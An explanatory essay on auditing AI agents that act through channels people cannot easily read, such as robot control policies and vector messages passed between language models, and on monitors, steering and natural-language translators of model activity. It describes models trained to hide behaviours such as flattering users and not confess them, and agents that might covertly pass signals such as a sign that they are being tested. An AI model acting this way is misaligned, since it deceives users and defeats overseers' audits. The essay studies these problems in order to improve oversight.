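- Machine-to-machine data includes the readings and control signals that pass between a heating system and the program that runs it. Each number may have a name, but people rarely look at the stream.
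- Vectors passed between models are activations that one language model sends to another in place of text.

The argument that such agents are harder to audit runs as follows:

1. Audits of internals rely on features that auditors can read.
2. Auditors can read features only if they can perceive the data, have names for what it contains, or can render it.
3. Some agents act through channels where all three are weak.
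4. Therefore audits of internals reveal less about those agents.

### Do audits need readable features?

Readable features have helped less than one might expect, even in audits of language models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and not to confess it. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if at least one was correct. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone, and 52% to 58% of the time with tools that used a second model to write many varied prompts. SAEs and the logit lens helped little with any type of model, and steering the models towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%.

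The best tools worked by getting the models to write something revealing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar pattern in audits of models with planted biases in medical decisions. Black-box audits succeeded more often when a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). Auditors of a motor controller have no written reasoning to read, so they may depend more on internals than auditors of a chatbot do.

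Access to internals does sometimes help. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), steering often revealed substantial bias where black-box tests had shown little. In the medical audits, all three white-box tools helped find racial biases, but steering made biases about age harder to find. *Pando* (2026) recommends comparing each white-box tool with a black-box audit on the same budget. Otherwise, an apparent gain may only mean that the auditors got more out of the model by questioning it.

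If auditors have recordings of a robot failing, they can also train a classifier to recognise the internal activity that accompanies failure, without knowing what any of it represents. One recent experiment on robots compares this approach with one based on named features.

### Detecting robot failures from internal features

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, studied three VLAs in simulation: OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA. They also tested π0.5 on a real arm. Their method has six steps:

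1. Record the policy's activity at every token while the robot works, and train an SAE on it.
2. List concepts in advance. Some are states, such as "bowl grasped", and others are decisions, such as "close the gripper next". The simulator labels every frame with the concepts that are true.
3. Name a feature after a concept only if the concept is true at least 90% of the times the feature is active, and the feature is active on at least 5% of the concept's occurrences. Check the name again on new attempts.
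4. For features named after decisions, hold the feature at a high value and see whether the arm moves as the name predicts.
5. Record whether each named feature is active, how often it has been active recently and how often it has switched on or off. Train a simple classifier to turn these numbers into a failure score, and raise an alarm if the score stays high for three frames.
6. Work out which concepts contributed most to the alarm, and have a language model describe them.

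The last step is possible because the score is a weighted sum. If z is the list of recorded numbers, w the list of weights, and z̄ and s̄ the averages over successful attempts, then

s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Suppose the feature for "bowl grasped" is active in half of the recent frames of a typical success, and its weight is −2. If it has not been active in any recent frame, it adds −2 × (0 − 0.5) = 1 to the failure score.

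In OpenVLA, the researchers found dozens of features whose names held on new attempts. As controls, they applied the same rule to the original units, random directions and features from an untrained copy of the network, and couldn't name any of them. The contrast was weaker in π0.5, where some concepts could be named even with random directions. The researchers could name 42 to 53 concepts per task with SAE features, 13 to 16 with single activations and 8 to 11 with random directions.

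The researchers tested whether naming the features made their monitor perform worse by comparing it with one that used all of the layer's activity and no names. The table gives the AUROC (guessing scores 0.5) and the share of successful attempts that set off a false alarm. Spatial, Object and Goal are sets of simulated tasks.

| Policy and task | AUROC, all activity | AUROC, named features | False alarms, all activity | False alarms, named features |
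|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2% | 3% |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.91 | 0.89 | 7% | 5% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 | 7% | 5% |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 | 4% | 4% |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 | 3% | 2% |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 6% | 3% |
| π0.5, real arm, pot and lid | 0.74 | 0.70 | 13% | 13% |
| π0.5, real arm, stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 | 13% | 0% |

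The two monitors did about equally well on most tasks, so using named features reduced accuracy only slightly but wasn't necessary for detecting failures. In simulation, the monitor using π0.5's named features detected 99% of failures, typically 10 steps after the attempt started to go wrong. The monitor using all the activity detected 95%, typically after 25 steps. An alarm based only on how long an attempt had lasted came 49 to 158 steps after things went wrong, so neither monitor was relying on elapsed time alone.

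LingBot-VLA's scores are low partly because the monitors received only the first few frames of each attempt. Most of the failures with the pot happened later, after both arms had grasped it.

On the real arm, the results could have been due to chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to short recordings, since an operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds. They rule out the small number of attempts because a monitor for OpenVLA worked well when trained on equally few simulated attempts. But that test used a different policy as well as a simulator, so other differences between simulated and real robots could also play a part. The best of several alternative monitors caught 8 of 11 failures with the pot and lid, but choosing the best one after seeing the results overstates how well it works.

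Explaining failures was much harder than detecting them. The language model's notes gave the right type of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and about a third of π0.5's failures in simulation. A fixed rule applied to the same record did about as well, so the researchers attribute the errors to the list of concepts, which didn't cover the stages that distinguish one type of failure from another. On the real arm, the notes were right for 3 of the 8 failures that could be checked. Another three couldn't be checked because the robot's hand hid the lid.

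These results narrow the first premise. Auditors can detect a failure without readable features if they have already recorded it many times. They need readable features to explain the failure, or to look for a behaviour that has never appeared in their recordings, since they have no examples of it to train a classifier on. The explanations also support the second premise, because their quality was limited by the names that the simulator and sensors could supply.

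### Messages made of vectors

Robots are not the clearest case for the third premise, because people can watch what a robot does. Vectors passed between models can't be watched, and their numbers have no names. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), one language model sends another its last-layer activations, and the second model's input becomes

E = [e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), h₁, h₂, …, h_L, e(xⱼ)]

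Here e(x) is the usual vector for token x, h₁ to h_L are the sender's activations, and xᵢ and xⱼ are special tokens that mark the start and end of the message. A small trained network first adjusts the activations so that the receiver can use them.

Developers have agents exchange vectors because a vector can hold far more information than a token of text. *Beyond tokens* (2026) puts the capacity of one token at about 15 bits, enough to choose one of 32,768 tokens, and that of one activation vector at about 40,000 bits, enough for 2,500 numbers of 16 bits each. These are upper limits, and the receiving agent may use very little of that information. According to *Beyond tokens*, developers mostly keep text for final answers and justifications, where people need to check the result, and use vectors for the steps in between. An auditor could then read the answer but not the exchange that produced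 it.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested such messages without trying to read them. They replaced the message just before it reached the receiver and kept everything else the same. If A is the receiver's accuracy, the effect of the real message splits into two parts:

A(real) − A(none) = [A(other) − A(none)] + [A(real) − A(other)]

"Other" is a message that the sender produced while working on a different problem. The first bracket is the effect of receiving any message of this kind, and the second is the effect of the message being about the right problem.

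With the small model Qwen3-4B on a set of school mathematics problems, the message lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point. Messages about other problems lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, and having the right content raised it back by 5.2, so an auditor who looked only at the net change might wrongly think the receiver ignored the message. On harder problems, the message raised accuracy by 15 points, but messages about the wrong problem also raised it by 8.3. Each test used 100 problems or fewer, and the pattern differed in a larger model, so the method is more useful here than the exact numbers.

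Zhang and Emu also had the receiver write a message to itself, using the same amount of computation. On the school problems, this helped Qwen3-4B about as much as the sender's message did. Relevant content can therefore help even if a second agent adds nothing. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) applies a similar replacement test to models that write by refining a whole text in stages.

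These tests show whether a message affects the answer, but not what the message contains. Two agents might also exchange information that doesn't change their accuracy, such as a sign that somebody is testing them, and auditors would have to measure other behaviour to notice it. Pierucci and colleagues raise the possibility that representations with no human equivalent could spread among agents while people see only part of them in the agents' text.

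### Four ways to audit what people can't perceive

Auditors can respond in four ways, which work best in combination because each misses different things.

| Response | What auditors gain | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Render the actions in a simulator | A visible result, safely repeated many times | Whatever the simulator leaves out, and the reasons for an action |
| Use expert databases | Names for known properties | Properties and families that nobody has labeled |
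| Intervene on activity without naming it | Evidence of what the activity does | What it represents, and effects in untested situations |
| Train a model to translate the activity | Sentences that people can read | False details, and properties that no text describes |

A rendering shows what an agent does more clearly than why it does it. If a video shows a gripper closing just short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy estimated the bowl's position incorrectly or decided to close too early. Ahmed and colleagues try to distinguish these explanations by checking whether the feature for "gripper near bowl" was active when the decision to close appeared.

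With a database, auditors can look for properties they can't see in the data, but a match may reflect similarity to related examples rather than the property itself. Yu and Olson (2026), in *VFUSE*, trained classifiers to tell hazardous proteins from harmless ones using the activity of two open protein models. Their best classifier had an AUROC of 0.88 when related proteins could appear in both the training and test data, and 0.82 when they couldn't. At an earlier layer of the same model, separating related proteins in this way lowered the score from 0.72 to 0.60, not far above chance. The classifiers had apparently learned, in part, to recognise protein families, which would be little help with a hazard unlike any in the database. In early tests, steering with these features did not change the hazard scores that a separate classifier gave the model's designs.

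Language models can label features that have no labels in databases, which in some protein models is most of them. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a low score may then reflect a poor description by the language model rather than the feature itself. It proposes turning each label into a falsifiable prediction.

Researchers can locate and alter a model's activity without a label for what it means. But a label can lead auditors to expect the wrong effect. When Ahmed and colleagues strengthened features named after movements in OpenVLA, the arm moved as expected for 12 of 14 concepts. In π0.5, however, strengthening the feature for moving in one direction cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Probes trained with labels also pointed the wrong way, so the reversal comes from how π0.5 represents movements rather than from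 a naming error. An intervention can also miss a feature that matters only in rare situations, because removing a feature has no effect while it is inactive.

### Can a translator be trusted?

Translating a model's internal activity into sentences has been tried mostly on language models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs), which produce such translations, and asked it to investigate a model deliberately trained to be misaligned. The agent found the root cause of the misalignment more often than agents with other tools did, and could do so without the model's training data.

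Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs reveal things that a model can't or won't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or a writer's native language. It usually did better when it read translations of its own activity than the original text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a good enough reader could find some of this hidden knowledge there.

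More training doesn't always make a translator better for auditing. The NLAs kept getting better at reconstructing activity over 500 rounds of training, but after the first 100 they got worse at revealing a book's period and the methods the model had used to solve mathematics problems. The information that helps reconstruct activity may not be the information an auditor needs. Briefly rewarding true claims at the end of training made the texts more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made the texts vague.

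*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a truthful translation. If the translator swaps the words "honest" and "deceptive" in every text and the reconstructor swaps them back, the reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but anyone who reads the texts will draw the opposite conclusion.

Denamganaï then tested how well readers could use translations from two language models. A reader had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set where every other account contained one or two false claims. The score is the reader's improvement over uninformative evidence, as a share of the largest improvement possible. For example, if readers were right 50% of the time with uninformative evidence and 56% with the translations, the score would be 6/50, or 12%. A language model acting as the reader scored 12%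 with one model's translations and about 25% with the other's, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation. The translations were much better for identifying which conversation the activity came from. They can therefore suggest what to investigate, but they are weak evidence for any particular claim.

The two studies disagree about why translators rarely reveal that a misleading hint caused a model's answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information may not be in the activations. Denamganaï found it there with a simple probe, although the translations never mentioned the hint. The studies used different models and tasks, so both could be right, but in Denamganaï's models the translator was at least part of the problem.

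Translation may be possible even for models that don't use words. In *Inter-Model Semantic Hub*, Fatehi (2026) connected the DNA model Evo 2 to four language models without training any of them. Fatehi calculated a matrix that converts Evo 2's vector for a gene into the vector the language model produces for the gene's name and description. The language models then answered five-option questions about new genes, which they received only as converted vectors. They were right 37% to 46% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and for shuffled DNA.

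The vector mainly identifies the gene, and the language model answers from what it learned in its earlier training. An auditor could use such a connection to learn that a sequence resembles a well-known gene, but not that it does something nobody has written about. A similar connection for a walking controller would need many movements paired with written descriptions.

### When only part of a system is readable

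Many agents combine readable and unreadable channels, and auditors may be tempted to examine only the readable ones. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) gives the example of a medical model that receives a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. Explaining each input separately produces a heatmap over the lungs and a set of highlighted words, which suggests that the model used both, even if it based its diagnosis entirely on the words "common cold" in the notes. Agarwal recommends removing one input and measuring how the explanation of the other changes.

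The instruction is the easiest of a robot's inputs to read. Grant and colleagues could detect the type of instruction almost perfectly inside vision-language-action models, even where it made little difference to what the robot did. An auditor who found the instruction inside the network could therefore wrongly conclude that the robot would obey it. The action expert is harder to read, but it also contains information that auditors need. In simulation, Ahmed and colleagues caught 84% of π0.5's failures with features from the action expert alone and 99% when they added features from the backbone.

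Feature names in the action expert can also be less informative than they seem. On the real arm, more than half of the variation in the action expert's activity at the last step copied the movement it was about to output. A feature named "moving down" may therefore reflect the motor command rather than the decision behind it. At the first step, when the action expert's input is still noise, none of the SAE features received a name.

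### What labels on a fifth of the features can miss

Suppose that a fifth of a network's features have labels, and that a dangerous behaviour depends on three features. If each feature's chance of having a label is independent of the others, then

chance that all three have labels = 0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8%

chance that at least one has a label = 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, or 48.8%

An auditor would therefore find some sign of the behaviour almost half the time, but would almost never see all of it. The chance that exactly one feature has a label is 3 × 0.2 × 0.8² = 38.4%, so in about 79% of the cases where the auditor finds anything, the other two features have no label. If the only label is "gripper closing", the auditor may see nothing unusual in it.

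In practice, labels are rarely independent. In simulated π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues' monitor used 4,425 named features, but many shared a name, so they covered only 31 concepts. If the three features behind a behaviour are always either all labelled or all unlabelled, the chance of seeing all three rises to 20%, and the chance of seeing at least one falls to 20%.

Labels can also be concentrated in one part of a system. Suppose that half of a robot's features are in its backbone, where 40% have labels, and half are in its action network, where none do. Overall, 20% of its features have labels. The chance of finding at least one label is 1 − 0.6³, or 78.4%, for a behaviour that depends on three backbone features, and zero for one that depends on three features in the action network. Labels may also be rarer for features involved in unusual behaviour, because researchers have fewer examples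 to help name them.

### What an audit report should disclose

Auditors should report coverage separately for each channel and each part of the system, because an overall figure can hide a part with no labels. They should list the layers they examined, the share of features with labels, and how much of the activity their SAE failed to reproduce. They should count a label only if it predicted activity on new data. For example, Hu and colleagues report that every SAE feature they used from the protein model ESMC has a description, but that alone doesn't show how many of the descriptions are right.

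The report should also give results for controls, including an untrained network, random directions, shuffled labels and a black-box audit with the same budget. Without the untrained network, readers can't tell how much of a probe's score the inputs alone could explain. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests on the real arm, probes for states and movements scored 0.998 in π0.5's trained backbone and 0.87 in an untrained copy, which still received the camera images and joint readings. In the action expert, the untrained score was 0.51, close to guessing. If the audit includes an alarm, readers also need the false-alarm rate and the number of real failures behind the result.

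Auditors who run causal tests should state which activity they changed, by how much, and what happened when they made random changes of the same size. They should also report changes that had no effect or the opposite of the expected one, and say whether they tested the real system or only a simulation. If they ran no causal tests, they should describe a feature's label only as a prediction of when the feature is active.
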